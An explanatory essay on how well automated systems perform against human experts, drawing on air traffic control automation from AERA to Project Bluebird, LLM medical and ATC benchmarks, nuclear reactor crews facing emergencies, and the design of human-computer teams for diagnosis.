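The FAA called the plan AERA, originally short for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control. The FAA's *The AERA Concept* (1981) described a computer that would predict flight paths 10 to 30 minutes ahead and look for conflicts. The computer would then choose a solution that disturbed the flights as little as possible, send the instructions to the aircraft and check that they complied. The controller would manage the system, could step in at any point, and would still handle situations too complex for an algorithm.

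Flights from New York to Washington show why the FAA wanted this. They would have burned the least fuel at 24,000 to 26,000 feet, but until shortly before 1981 a standing restriction kept them at 16,000 to 17,000 feet, where they burned 7–8% more. Such restrictions keep streams of traffic apart so that nobody has to coordinate individual flights. The team calculated that lifting one such restriction in the Northeast would lead to a potential conflict only 1% of the time. The airspace had plenty of room, but controllers didn't have time to check each flight separately.

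*Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System*, part of a 1982 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives preliminary estimates that automation would let a controller handle perhaps twice as many aircraft and save US airlines about 3% of their fuel. The first estimate was a forecast by an FAA official.

Doubling the number of aircraft per controller also makes a computer failure more dangerous. The FAA team answered that traffic would thin out automatically until controllers could manage it with the equipment that still worked. One proposal was to continually store backup clearances at neighbouring centres, which could send them if a whole centre failed.

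### Why AERA never took over

AERA needed new computers. The FAA intended to introduce it with the last part of the Advanced Automation System, a huge project to replace controllers' computers and workstations across the country. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1998), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, records how the estimates grew:

| Year of estimate | Development cost | Completion |
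|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $2.5 billion | 1996 |
| 1988 | $4.8 billion | 1998 |
| 1994 | Up to $7.6 billion | As late as 2003 |

Allen Li, also testifying for the GAO in *Advanced Automation System* (1994), blamed an overambitious plan and weak supervision of the contractor, IBM. He added that the FAA had been slow to decide what it wanted, including how an electronic version of controllers' paper flight strips should look. One of the FAA's extreme demands was that the system malfunction for no more than three seconds a year, compared with two hours for the existing equipment. The FAA later relaxed this limit to five minutes.

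In 1994 the FAA cancelled the part of the system that was meant to run AERA, and cut back or replaced most of the rest. It had spent about $2.6 billion by then, and the GAO judged that $1.5 billion of this was wasted.

The full AERA system never controlled live traffic, so none of this shows that controllers were better than it at separating aircraft. The project failed because of problems with software, supervision and money.

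Gary Nelson (2024), in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, recalls working on AERA at MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that developed it for the FAA. The final phase, AERA 3, would have replaced human sector controllers. Nelson's team found that airlines would gain more from better routes than the whole system cost, but that the FAA would not save money. Nelson still regrets the programme's cancellation, so he is not neutral, but the finding about the FAA was inconvenient for his own side.

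*Back To The Future*, a paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), links the AERA project to the controllers' strike of 1981, after which President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers. The AERA concept is dated March 1981, before the strike began that summer, but the strike may well have made automation more attractive to the government.

The only AERA function Nelson knew to be in use by 2011 was a version of the flight plan probe, which checks a planned route for conflicts.

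### Seven minutes' warning

The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), also from MITRE, does this job. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) distinguishes between automating information, decisions and the actions that follow. AERA would have automated all three. URET automates information and leaves the decision to the controller, which makes it a decision support tool.

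*User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Benefits During Free Flight Phase 1* (Celio, Walker and McFarland, 2000) describes how URET predicts each aircraft's position and altitude up to 20 minutes ahead. URET uses the flight plan, radar positions, wind and temperature forecasts, and performance data for that type of aircraft, and it corrects the prediction as radar shows how fast the aircraft is actually flying, climbing or descending. If two predicted paths come too close, it displays an alert to one of the sectors involved. A controller can also enter a change of route or altitude as a trial to see whether it would cause a conflict before clearing the pilot to make it.

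Predictions become less accurate further into the future. If URET's estimate of an aircraft's speed is off by 5 knots, the predicted position will be off by about 0.6 nautical miles after 7 minutes and 1.7 miles after 20. The 20-minute error is a third of the required 5-mile separation, and the other aircraft's predicted position may be wrong too. A tool that gives very early warnings will therefore either raise some unnecessary alerts or miss some real conflicts.

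Controllers at the Indianapolis and Memphis centres began using a prototype of URET daily on real traffic in 1997, and by 2000 about 800 staff had trained on it. It ran 22 hours a day because MITRE had not built it to run continuously and it needed time to restart.

Celio and colleagues measured safety by operational errors, which are cases where a controller's mistake let two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. They could not use collisions because, by their account, no two aircraft under radar control in the United States had collided through a controller's mistake or a failure of the control system in 35 years. In 21 operational errors at the two centres, URET gave an average of 7 minutes' warning, which is usually enough time to turn an aircraft or change its altitude.

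This is good evidence that a computer can catch conflicts that people miss, but it can't show which of them misses more, because the controller had made an error in all 21 cases. A fair comparison would also count the conflicts that URET failed to detect but controllers resolved in time. In some operational errors, the controller sees the conflict but does too little about it, so an alert adds nothing.

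Controllers could file a report when they thought URET had made a mistake. More than 80 reports, about 10% of the total, concerned missed alerts. In most of these cases, URET had detected the conflict but had alerted a different sector from the one the controller expected, or had displayed the information late. MITRE treated this partly as a training problem, but a controller who sees no alert in time is in much the same position as if URET had not detected the conflict.

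Fewer than 1% of the reports concerned false alerts, or at most about eight reports from two busy centres. Controllers probably ignored many unnecessary alerts without filing a report. The percentages are shares of all reports, including suggestions for improvement, so they do not measure how often alerts were wrong. Celio and colleagues also worked for the organisation that had developed the tool.

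Their estimates of fuel savings are weaker still. A quick analysis around Indianapolis suggested that a flight would save 1–2% of its fuel for each restriction removed. But managers can remove a restriction only if they decide that controllers with URET can safely do without it. The FAA was convinced enough to go ahead, and according to MITRE, a production version was running at six centres by April 2002.

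### Putting arrivals in order

Aircraft approaching a busy airport must land with safe gaps between them, and the landing order affects the total delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large aircraft could land at 12:00, a small one at 12:01 and another large one at 12:02. The gaps must be two minutes, or three when a small aircraft follows a large one, because large aircraft leave turbulence behind them.

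| Landing order | Landing times | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large, small, large | 12:00, 12:03, 12:05 | 5 minutes |
| Large, large, small | 12:00, 12:02, 12:05 | 4 minutes |
| Small, large, large | 12:01, 12:03, 12:05 | 6 minutes |

The second order saves a minute overall, but the small aircraft waits four minutes instead of two. Ten aircraft have more than 3.6 million possible orders. A computer can compare many of them in the time a controller needs to consider a few.

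Free Flight Phase 1, the FAA programme that brought URET into wider use, also included two arrival tools developed at NASA. The Traffic Management Advisor schedules aircraft on their way to the airport, and the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool suggests a runway and a place in the landing order. It is called passive because it does not suggest the turns and speeds that would produce that order. The controller still has to work those out, deal with a pilot who slows down early, and decide whether it is fair to make a small aircraft wait.

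### Programs take the trainee's test

Automating the controller's decisions has proved much harder. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues wrote in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (January 2026) that no system in operation anywhere automated these decisions. They said existing tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts but don't suggest what to do. That description fits en route control but is too broad for arrivals, given NASA's tools. They considered ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, the closest to automating decisions. It relied on heuristics and was not yet in operation.

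Carvell and colleagues belong to Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They thought progress had been slow partly because researchers simplified the job to suit their favourite technique. So they tested two programs on an adapted version of the exercises NATS uses to examine new trainees after a five-month basic course.

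One of the programs, Hawk, is a traditional expert system. Its builders took the rules from training materials and long interviews with experts, and arranged them in a decision tree. The other, Falcon, represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and altitudes. Instead of using expert rules for handling traffic, it repeatedly adjusts the points and altitudes at random and keeps the better versions, looking for a safe and efficient set of plans.

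Each program controlled traffic in three half-hour simulator exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor then read the reports and judged each skill satisfactory (a pass in the table) or unsatisfactory (a fail).

| Program and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
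| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in every skill, so both programs failed. Hawk improved a lot in seven months, after its builders changed it to find conflicts earlier and put more effort into getting aircraft to their agreed exit levels. But some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic, because both rounds seem to have used the same three exercises and the builders had read the assessor's comments on the first attempt.

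Neither program let aircraft get closer than the minimum distance, but both failed on safety because NATS teaches controllers to ensure separation, which is a stricter standard. Suppose an aircraft needs to climb through another's altitude and should be well past it by then. A careless trainee might let the aircraft climb all the way up. If the pilot reacts slowly or the aircraft climbs badly, the two could meet. Controllers learn to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed, so that they stay apart even if the controller says nothing more. The assessor counted six times when Hawk failed to ensure separation in this sense, and one unsafe clearance.

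Slatter had noticed that a program judged by an expert's opinion can lose marks for being different. This probably happened to Falcon in controlling, where its efficient but irregular solutions looked less like the taught technique than Hawk's did. A difference in style is less likely to explain the safety grade. Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is very little evidence of safety, because even if the exercises were typical of real traffic, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to two losses an hour.

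Running the same plans again with slower climbs and later responses from pilots would be a better test. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that should make this practical. It is a digital twin (a computer copy of a real system) of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, and it can run up to 200 times faster than real time. At that speed, a half-hour exercise takes nine seconds, and a thousand variations take two and a half hours.

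The trainee exercises ran on Bluebird's simulator and were set in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS uses for teaching. To check Bluebird's simulator, Carvell and colleagues fed it the instructions that real trainees had given on the college's own equipment. On average, the aircraft ended up within about a quarter of a nautical mile and 40 feet of their positions in the college's simulator. The programs therefore faced nearly the same traffic problems as trainees, but this check does not show that either simulator matches real aircraft so closely.

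At least seven instructors also graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by the programs. The instructors' rankings correlated at 0.59 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is only moderate agreement, so a borderline grade could easily depend on which instructor gives it. However, instructors were at least as consistent about the programs as about the trainees, so the method seems to work for both.

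Hawk's three satisfactory grades cover fewer skills than a trainee's would. The simulator passed Hawk's instructions directly to the aircraft, so Hawk never had to speak to pilots or understand them. It also did not have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors, because the exercises fixed the exit levels in advance. Its satisfactory grade for coordination means that it met those levels. Even a trainee who passes the basic course has several more stages of training before working alone. No experienced controllers took the exercises for comparison with the programs.

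### Language models on the radio

Large language models might be expected to do well at talking with pilots, which Bluebird left out. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine of them act as the controller for a small Cessna touring San Francisco Bay. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which now have successors, and six smaller models that anyone can download. Each model received the pilot's 36 real transmissions one at a time, and the researchers compared its replies with those of the real controllers.

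The models sounded like controllers but often got the substance wrong. Giving them a complete transcript of another flight as an example helped. Adding rules did not, even though a pilot had helped write them to prevent the models' earlier mistakes. The longest and strictest instructions produced the worst replies, because a model's own errors stayed in the conversation and led to more errors. In one case, a model that had been acknowledging every message answered "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and sent the pilot to the next controller. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controllers' words, it gave the correct instruction and radio frequency.

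This is a serious weakness because a controller can't rely on someone to go back and correct the record. But the test put the models at a disadvantage. They had only the conversation and some background notes, with no radar picture, so they could not have known about other aircraft nearby. The pilot's lines were also fixed, so if a model gave a sensible instruction that differed from the real one, the pilot's next transmission would not fit it. And one flight is too few to estimate how often any of these models would make a dangerous mistake.

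Ghazanfari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model with access to software tools resolved conflicts between aircraft without human help. They also cite CHATATC, which its developers trained on more than 80,000 records of past ground delays and deliberately kept out of safety-critical decisions.

Preparing training exercises is a safer use, because an instructor can check an exercise before anyone attempts it. In *AirTrafficGen*, Gould, De Ath and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write traffic scenarios for trainees, which is slow to do by hand. The models could produce busy, realistic traffic and place a particular kind of conflict where the researchers wanted it.

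### What the computer can take over

Computers are clearly better than controllers at calculation and monitoring. They can predict dozens of flight paths at once, compare thousands of landing orders, and keep checking every pair of aircraft when a person would be tired or busy with a difficult pilot. URET's 21 cases suggest that this advantage matters in practice, although its size is unknown.

When choosing what to do, Hawk came close to the standard for beginners on three simulator exercises that involved no radio conversation or negotiation. Nobody has shown that it could cope with an engine failure, a line of thunderstorms or a radar fault, any of which may force a controller to abandon the plan for the whole sector.

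The usual step between a simulator and real control is shadow running, in which a program receives live traffic data and makes decisions that never reach the pilots. The results for Hawk, Falcon and the language models don't include shadow running. It would expose the programs to real weather and real pilots, but it can test only the start of a program's plan. If the controller turns one aircraft and the program would have turned the other, the traffic follows the controller's choice, and the rest of the program's plan has to be tested in a simulator.

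## In which situations do human experts still do better?

Nobody has tested Hawk with an engine failure or a radar fault. Controllers may well handle these better, but nobody seems to have given controllers and a program the same engine failure and compared the results, so we can't yet count these as situations where human experts do better.

### What would show a human advantage?

A convincing comparison would give the expert and the program the same cases and information. It would use practising experts with their usual reference works and a current program, because a doctor who outscores a 2024 model may not outscore its successor. Answers would be checked against a standard independent of both. A later biopsy or an aircraft's recorded position is better than a panel's opinion, since a panel of doctors may prefer answers that sound like their own.

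Often there is no such standard. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a reasonable substitute. Two senior specialists separately reviewed each hospital case and then agreed on a diagnosis. They next reviewed the ward doctors' diagnosis and scored one from a randomly selected language model. The same specialists judged both the doctors and the models, but they were doctors themselves, and only 30 of their 330 evaluations were of the ward doctors' diagnoses.

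Using a language model as the judge doesn't make the standard neutral either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real cases in which more than 400 physicians gave substantially different ratings from matched AI evaluators.

Scoring rules can also favour AI over doctors. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd objects to the marking in the study of o1-preview. One plan counted as "helpful" even though it added an excessive bone marrow biopsy and four specialist consultations to reasonable steps. Doctors got no credit for leaving out the unnecessary tests.

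### When the written procedure does not fit the accident

In an emergency, American reactor operators have to follow written procedures step by step. These are much like an expert system on paper, with conditions to check and instructions that depend on the answers, including jumps to other procedures. If the procedures covered everything, operators would only need to read and obey them. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested whether following the procedures was enough.

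Roth and colleagues studied 11 crews at each of two plants. Some were regular shift crews and others were made up of staff with operating licences. The crews faced two kinds of accident on training simulators, with different versions at each plant. The researchers videotaped the crews and analysed 38 cases, looking for anything useful a crew did that no written step required.

In the first accident, water leaked from the reactor's high-pressure circuit into a low-pressure cooling system. A relief valve on that system discharged into a tank inside the containment, and the tank burst. The radiation made the accident look like an ordinary leak into the containment, so the crews ended up following the procedure for that kind of leak. At one plant, one step required them to find and isolate the leak but included no instructions for doing so. The other plant had a detailed procedure for this accident,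 but several crews could not reach it by following the steps, because the symptoms appeared at the wrong time.

In the second accident, the steam generators lost their water supply. While trying to restore it, the crew had to open and close a relief valve. The valve kept leaking afterwards, although its indicator showed it as closed. The pressure fell, but the crew was cooling the reactor quickly, which would have lowered the pressure even without a leak. To find the leak, the crew had to realise that the cooling could not explain the whole pressure drop.

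Roth and colleagues identified six kinds of problem that the written steps did not fully cover:

| What the crew had to work out | Accident versions where it arose (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| Whether a reading came from the crew's own actions or a fault | 4 |
| Whether the current route through the procedures was the right one | 3 |
| Where a leak was, when the step only required finding it | 1 |
| What to do when the relevant procedure was out of reach | 1 |
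| Whether a written step would do harm in this situation | 1 |
| Whether to start a safety system early, although it could delay another goal | 1 |

Most crews found the faults and acted on them. At the second plant, crews that had restored the water supply returned to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut the supply off again. Most recognised this and skipped those steps. Crews did much worse on the last problem in the table, where most did not realise they were allowed to start the safety system early and waited until conditions got bad enough for a written rule to apply.

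Crews often solved these problems by deliberate reasoning, studying diagrams of the pipes and discussing where the water could have come from. The Dreyfus brothers' picture of experts who simply respond applies to normal conditions, not to abnormal ones like these.

The study shows that human experts have an advantage over fixed written rules, although a smaller one than it first appears. Roth and colleagues accept that crews who followed the procedures by rote would eventually have reached steps that prevented severe core damage, although they would have reached them later and with the plant in a worse state.

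The study does not show that crews are better than a program at this kind of diagnosis. In an earlier exercise, CES, the simulation of an operator's thinking, ran on both versions of the leak into the low-pressure system. It detected disturbances sooner than the human crews and followed the implications of those disturbances more thoroughly, though the comparison was small, with one pair of instructors for each version.

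Severe accidents, in which the core overheats beyond what the plant was built to withstand, depend even more on judgement. In *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues (1994) expected less detailed guidance, less reliable data and more stress in such accidents. The first two make a rule-based program less useful, but unreliable data and stress also make people's judgement worse.

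### When the warning is false

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite system for detecting missile launches. Its computer reported five incoming American missiles, far fewer than expected in a first strike. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) recounts that after five minutes Petrov recorded a system malfunction instead of reporting an attack. He was right; according to RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

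Petrov overruled a machine, and this may have prevented a nuclear war. But Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that retaliation requires confirmation from several sources, so a report from him might not have led to a launch.

Petrov's own explanation is also hard to use. He insisted for the rest of his life that he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic. He recalled telling himself that he would not be the cause of a third world war, which gave him a reason to hope the alarm was false but no evidence that it was. The story reached the West only in the 1990s, through a Soviet general's memoirs, when people already knew that no attack had come.

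One correct decision is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on any night is 1 in 100,000 and that the system gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. There will be about 100 false alarms for every real one. An officer who dismisses every alarm without looking at the screen will be right about 99% of the time, but will also dismiss every real attack, with disastrous results.

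A program could make the same calculation if its designers gave it a realistic false alarm rate. It could also wait for a second source to confirm the warning. The National Security Archive describes an earlier American case in which radar and satellite reports showed that the alarm was false, so nobody had to rely on a gut feeling.

The crews in Roth and colleagues' study are better evidence that people can recognize a false reading, because there were more of them and the researchers recorded their actions as they happened. Most of the crews worked out that the relief valve was leaking although it read closed. It is therefore plausible that people have an advantage over a program that relies on unchecked sensor readings, but much of that advantage would disappear if the program could check one instrument against another.

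### When a new fact should change a judgement

Doctors have to revise their opinions as results arrive and know which results to ignore. A script concordance test measures this ability. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and adds a new fact. The person or program then rates how the fact affects the suggestion, from −2 (much less suitable) to +2 (much more suitable), where 0 means that the fact changes nothing.

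A panel of experts answers the same questions to produce the scoring key. *A digital recipe for enhancing clinical reasoning* gives the usual formula:

credit = panel members who chose this answer ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose six of ten experts choose 0, three choose +1 and one chooses −1. An answer of 0 earns full credit, +1 earns 3/6 (0.5), −1 earns 1/6 (about 0.17) and +2 earns nothing.

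Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues assembled 750 of these questions in 2025 and gave them to ten language models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. The models did about as well as first- or second-year medical students but worse than senior residents and fully qualified physicians. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models, lists 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians as the human participants.

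About 30% of the questions added a fact that should have made no difference. Doctors ignored these facts, but the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time. If these mistakes earned no credit, a model would lose 27 points out of 100. The real loss must be smaller, because some wrong answers earn partial credit, but this weakness could explain much of the gap between models and doctors.

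More reasoning did not reliably help. In the earlier version, o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, scored 58.5%, while GPT-4o, which does not, scored 63.6%. A model that reasons at length may have more chances to invent a use for an irrelevant fact. But o3, which also reasons before answering, came first in the later version.

Doctors wrote the scoring key, so the test fails one of the conditions for a fair comparison. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a key from 13 geriatricians, states that its scores reflect agreement with expert opinion, not an outside standard. This matters because the test is about weighing evidence, which Dawes found people do badly. If a panel reacts too little to an important medical test result, a model that reacts correctly loses marks.

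The result for irrelevant facts is harder to dismiss, because the panels would have to be wrong about relevance repeatedly. It shows that humans had an advantage over the models of early 2025. That advantage is probably shrinking, since o3 and GPT-4o both have successors. Mass General Brigham reported that newer models generally did better than older ones on a different set of cases, with overall scores from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

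### When somebody has to examine the patient

A program that reads a patient's record depends on what a clinician chose to write down. The neonatal nurses whom Kahneman and Klein described noticed signs of infection that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Nobody would have thought to enter these signs in the chart, so a program reading it could not have used them.

A person can feel a rigid abdomen and a text program can't, but it is less clear how much this helps with the diagnosis, or whether it takes an expert. In de Dombal's trial, clinicians examined the patients, but the program was better at combining their findings. In the AMIE study, the clinic's doctors could examine their patients and also had AMIE's suggestions, but their diagnoses were rated only about as highly as AMIE's.

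A better test would have an expert examine each patient freely, while a nurse collected only the data the program required. Later test results would show which diagnosis was right. When only the expert was right, researchers could check whether the decisive clue was missing from the program's data. Until someone runs such a test, the expert's advantage is plausible but its size is unknown.

### When the traffic is abnormal

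Suppose an aircraft at 28,000 feet loses an engine and starts to sink at 500 feet a minute. Another aircraft is crossing its path at 25,000 feet. In just over four minutes, the two will be less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. A tool that relies on the flight plan will keep predicting that the first aircraft will stay level until radar shows the descent.

When an aircraft has a failure in flight, there is good reason to expect a human controller to have an advantage over a program like Hawk, which does not listen to the radio. The controller may know sooner, because the pilot can announce the failure before the aircraft has lost any height. An experienced controller will also expect the pilot to want a nearby airport and to have little time for long instructions, and can start moving other aircraft out of the way.

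A computer might do better than a controller when an aircraft has a failure in flight. Once somebody has entered the failure, the computer can check the aircraft's new descent path for conflicts with all other traffic almost at once. Controllers rarely face real emergencies, so they get little of the practice that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skilled intuition.

The AERA plan gave controllers the situations that were too complex for an algorithm, on the assumption that people would cope with them better. A human advantage in abnormal traffic is plausible but has not yet been tested. Project Bluebird could test it by adding a failure at an unannounced moment to exercises for both controllers and programs.

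### Brittleness, old and new

Expert systems and written procedures fail in these situations for much the same reason. A rule works in the circumstances its author had in mind. If the circumstances change, the inference engine keeps applying the rule unless another rule prevents it.

Developers can add a rule for each gap they find, but faults also occur together. Twenty possible faults can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Timing matters too, as it did for the crews who could not reach the right procedure. Roth and colleagues doubted that anyone could write detailed guidance for every contingency.

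Large language models have far fewer gaps of this kind. The researchers who tested o1-preview on the *New England Journal* cases did not have to leave out any diseases, whereas INTERNIST-1's builders did. But models still do worse when the material differs from examination questions. Medical Economics (2026) reports a drop in scores on BRIDGE, a test that uses text from health records, case reports and consultations. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were much less accurate on decisions drawn from real hospital data than on examinations. Neither result shows that doctors do better than models, because doctors might also do worse on messy records than on tidy questions.

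Language models' failures are also harder to predict than those of expert systems. The research group HealthRex had models attempt each of a set of tasks in a patient-record system three times. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 46.3% of attempts. It completed 57.4% of the tasks at least once but only 28% all three times, so its results were inconsistent on about 29% of the tasks. An expert system normally makes the same error each time it is given the same case, and its builders can find the rule responsible.

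An average score can also hide serious mistakes. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians and 11 models sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. Five of the models agreed with the reference standard at least as well as the clinicians did as a group. But several models confused the lowest risk class with the highest, which no clinician did. Experts plausibly make fewer absurd mistakes than models with similar average scores, but 30 cases are too few to establish this.

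### Where people are the weaker side

The same eight clinicians ranged from 0.15 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference standard and 0 is no better than chance. A program that performs worse than the best clinician may therefore still perform much better than the one on duty.

One study in Kenya found no human advantage in local knowledge, another supposed strength of human experts. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, clinicians scored 4.33 for taking account of regional, cultural and practical circumstances, and o3 scored 4.86. For following medical guidelines, the clinicians scored 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The study rated written answers, which suit language models, but the cases came from the clinicians' own country.

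People also overlook possible causes, as the experts in Berner's study did. And they get tired, which may be one reason Goldberg's formulas did better than the psychologists they were modeled on.

The reactor crews had other human weaknesses. In each version of the accidents, one crew, about a tenth of those taking part, failed to identify the problem. Two crews at the second plant at first blamed the falling pressure on the cooling, although a valve was leaking. In another crew, one member knew that the tank in the containment had burst but did not tell the others, and the crew found the leak late.

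Crews also had trouble doing two things at once. In the leak accidents, they had to find the leak and reach the procedure for cooling down the reactor. In six crews, some members searched for the leak while the others continued with the written steps. These crews reached the cooldown procedure after 33 minutes on average. Ten crews switched back and forth between the two jobs and took 52 minutes. A computer could have kept searching for the leak while the whole crew worked through the procedure.

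## What happens when an expert works with the program?

Having a computer search for the leak while the crew follows the procedure would seem to combine the strengths of both. The crew would still have to decide whether to believe the computer's finding, and a wrong decision can cancel the benefit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly, a doctor working alone diagnoses 70, and their mistakes are unrelated:

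| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 63 | 27 |
| Program wrong | 7 | 3 |

For 97 patients, at least one of the doctor and the program has the right answer. In 34 of those cases only one is right, the program in 27 and the doctor in 7, and the doctor has to choose between the two answers. A doctor who always accepts the program's answer gets 90 patients right, the same as the program alone. A doctor who never accepts it gets 70, and one who tosses a coin over every disagreement gets about 80. To beat the program, the doctor has to rightly keep his own diagnosis in more of the 7 cases than he wrongly keeps it in the 27. If he rightly keeps it in 5 of the 7, he can wrongly keep it in at most 4 of the 27.

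The more accurate the program is, the fewer errors the doctor can correct. If it is right for 98 of 100 patients, he can correct its answer for only one or two, but could wrongly overrule it for about 29.

Difficulty choosing between two answers may also help explain why the clinic doctors in the AMIE study diagnosed only about as well as AMIE, despite having its suggestions.

### Collecting data and catching mistakes

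David Woods, who later helped build CES, the simulation of a reactor operator, thought expert systems gave their users the wrong job. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), he described a typical consultation. The user starts the session, and the program controls the data collection and then prints a solution. The user can ask for an explanation, which is usually a justification of the solution, and then accepts or overrides the solution.

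In this arrangement, the designers automate the reasoning and leave the user to gather data and catch the program's mistakes. When a doctor won't accept the program's answer, they tend to see the doctor as the problem. Woods quotes a proposal to let physicians enter facts they considered important "even if they are not used internally". Entering those facts might make doctors more willing to use the program, but it wouldn't affect the diagnosis.

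Catching the program's mistakes is the harder task. The user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the program's solution. A doctor who overrules a correct program may have to explain a patient's death, while one who follows a wrong program can at least cite its advice. Woods feared that such users would either always find a reason to distrust the program and reject its solutions, or never override it. He cites reports of the same problem with simpler decision aids and factory automation. Doctors who refer a patient to a human specialist mostly avoid this problem, because the specialist usually takes over both the case and the responsibility for it.

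Woods quotes an engineer who described the problem in circuit design. A program lays out a chip but leaves five wires unconnected for the designer to connect. The designer doesn't know why the program put the parts where it did or why the last wires wouldn't fit, so he has to think through the whole layout from the beginning.

A user could instead work out an answer first and then compare it with the program's. That guards against accepting the program's answer without question, but it takes at least as long as doing the job without the program. It also produces the 34 disagreements in the table without helping to settle them. Woods objected that the person and the program then duplicate each other's work, when each could be doing what the other does badly.

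His article made an argument about design and did not report a trial, and he acknowledged that no one knew much about how well people can recognise a machine's wrong answers. But the example of the coin-tossing doctor shows arithmetically that a team can do worse than the program alone, as he warned.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

The team behind INTERNIST-1 reached a similar view after a decade of running consultations. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*, Miller (2010) recalls that one case typically took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes. The clinician had to translate the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary, type them in, and watch as it slowly worked through the case. Only people with access to a particular computer facility at Stanford could run the program themselves.

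The team also realised that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult. A doctor who has narrowed the possibilities to two diseases may only need to know which finding would distinguish them, and an hour-long consultation that starts from the beginning is a poor way to find out.

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) named the old design, in which a physician turned to the program for advice, answered its questions and otherwise deferred to it. They thought this ambitious model was partly why so few doctors had taken up diagnostic expert systems. Shortliffe, whose own MYCIN had controlled the questioning in much the same way, agreed in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991) that the design wasted physicians' skill in observing patients and gave them too little control over how the program used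 its knowledge.

QMR, the replacement, kept INTERNIST-1's knowledge base but let the doctor decide what to ask. It answered within seconds or a few minutes.

| What the doctor enters | What QMR displays |
|---|---|
| A few puzzling findings | A ranked list of diseases, or combinations of related diseases, that would fit them |
| A suspected diagnosis | The findings it explains, the expected findings that are absent, and what to check next |
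| A known disease, such as diabetes | Findings that would reveal its complications |

In one of Miller's examples, a doctor enters a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood. QMR lists 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. Nobody can investigate 135 possibilities, so the doctor still has to filter the list. But the doctor no longer has to accept or reject one verdict, and finding a single overlooked disease near the top may be worth the minute it took. This use suits such programs, which in Berner's test often suggested relevant diagnoses that the experts had missed.

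Research on people advising other people also supports shared control. Woods describes a study by Alty and Coombs of a university's computer advisers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought about them and announced a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the visitor had. In the better sessions, the adviser and visitor worked out together what the problem was. However, the visitors in those sessions were experienced computer users, who may have got more out of any adviser, so shared control may not fully explain why the sessions went better.

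By the mid-1980s, a few researchers were building programs that criticised a doctor's treatment plan instead of proposing one. The doctor entered the plan first, and the program checked it for side effects, missing preconditions and forgotten facts. The doctor had therefore thought about the case before seeing any advice.

### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Woods had asked whether a program that offers its own solution makes people consider more possibilities or fewer. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, put the question to the test with 30 airline pilots, who had 9,300 hours of commercial flying on average. Each pilot handled the same four cases, in which a flight already in the air might need a new route. Ten pilots used each version of a planning tool:

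| Version | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Sketching | Calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes for routes that the pilot drew on a map |
| Sketching with constraints | Also found the shortest route within limits the pilot set, such as "no more than light turbulence" |
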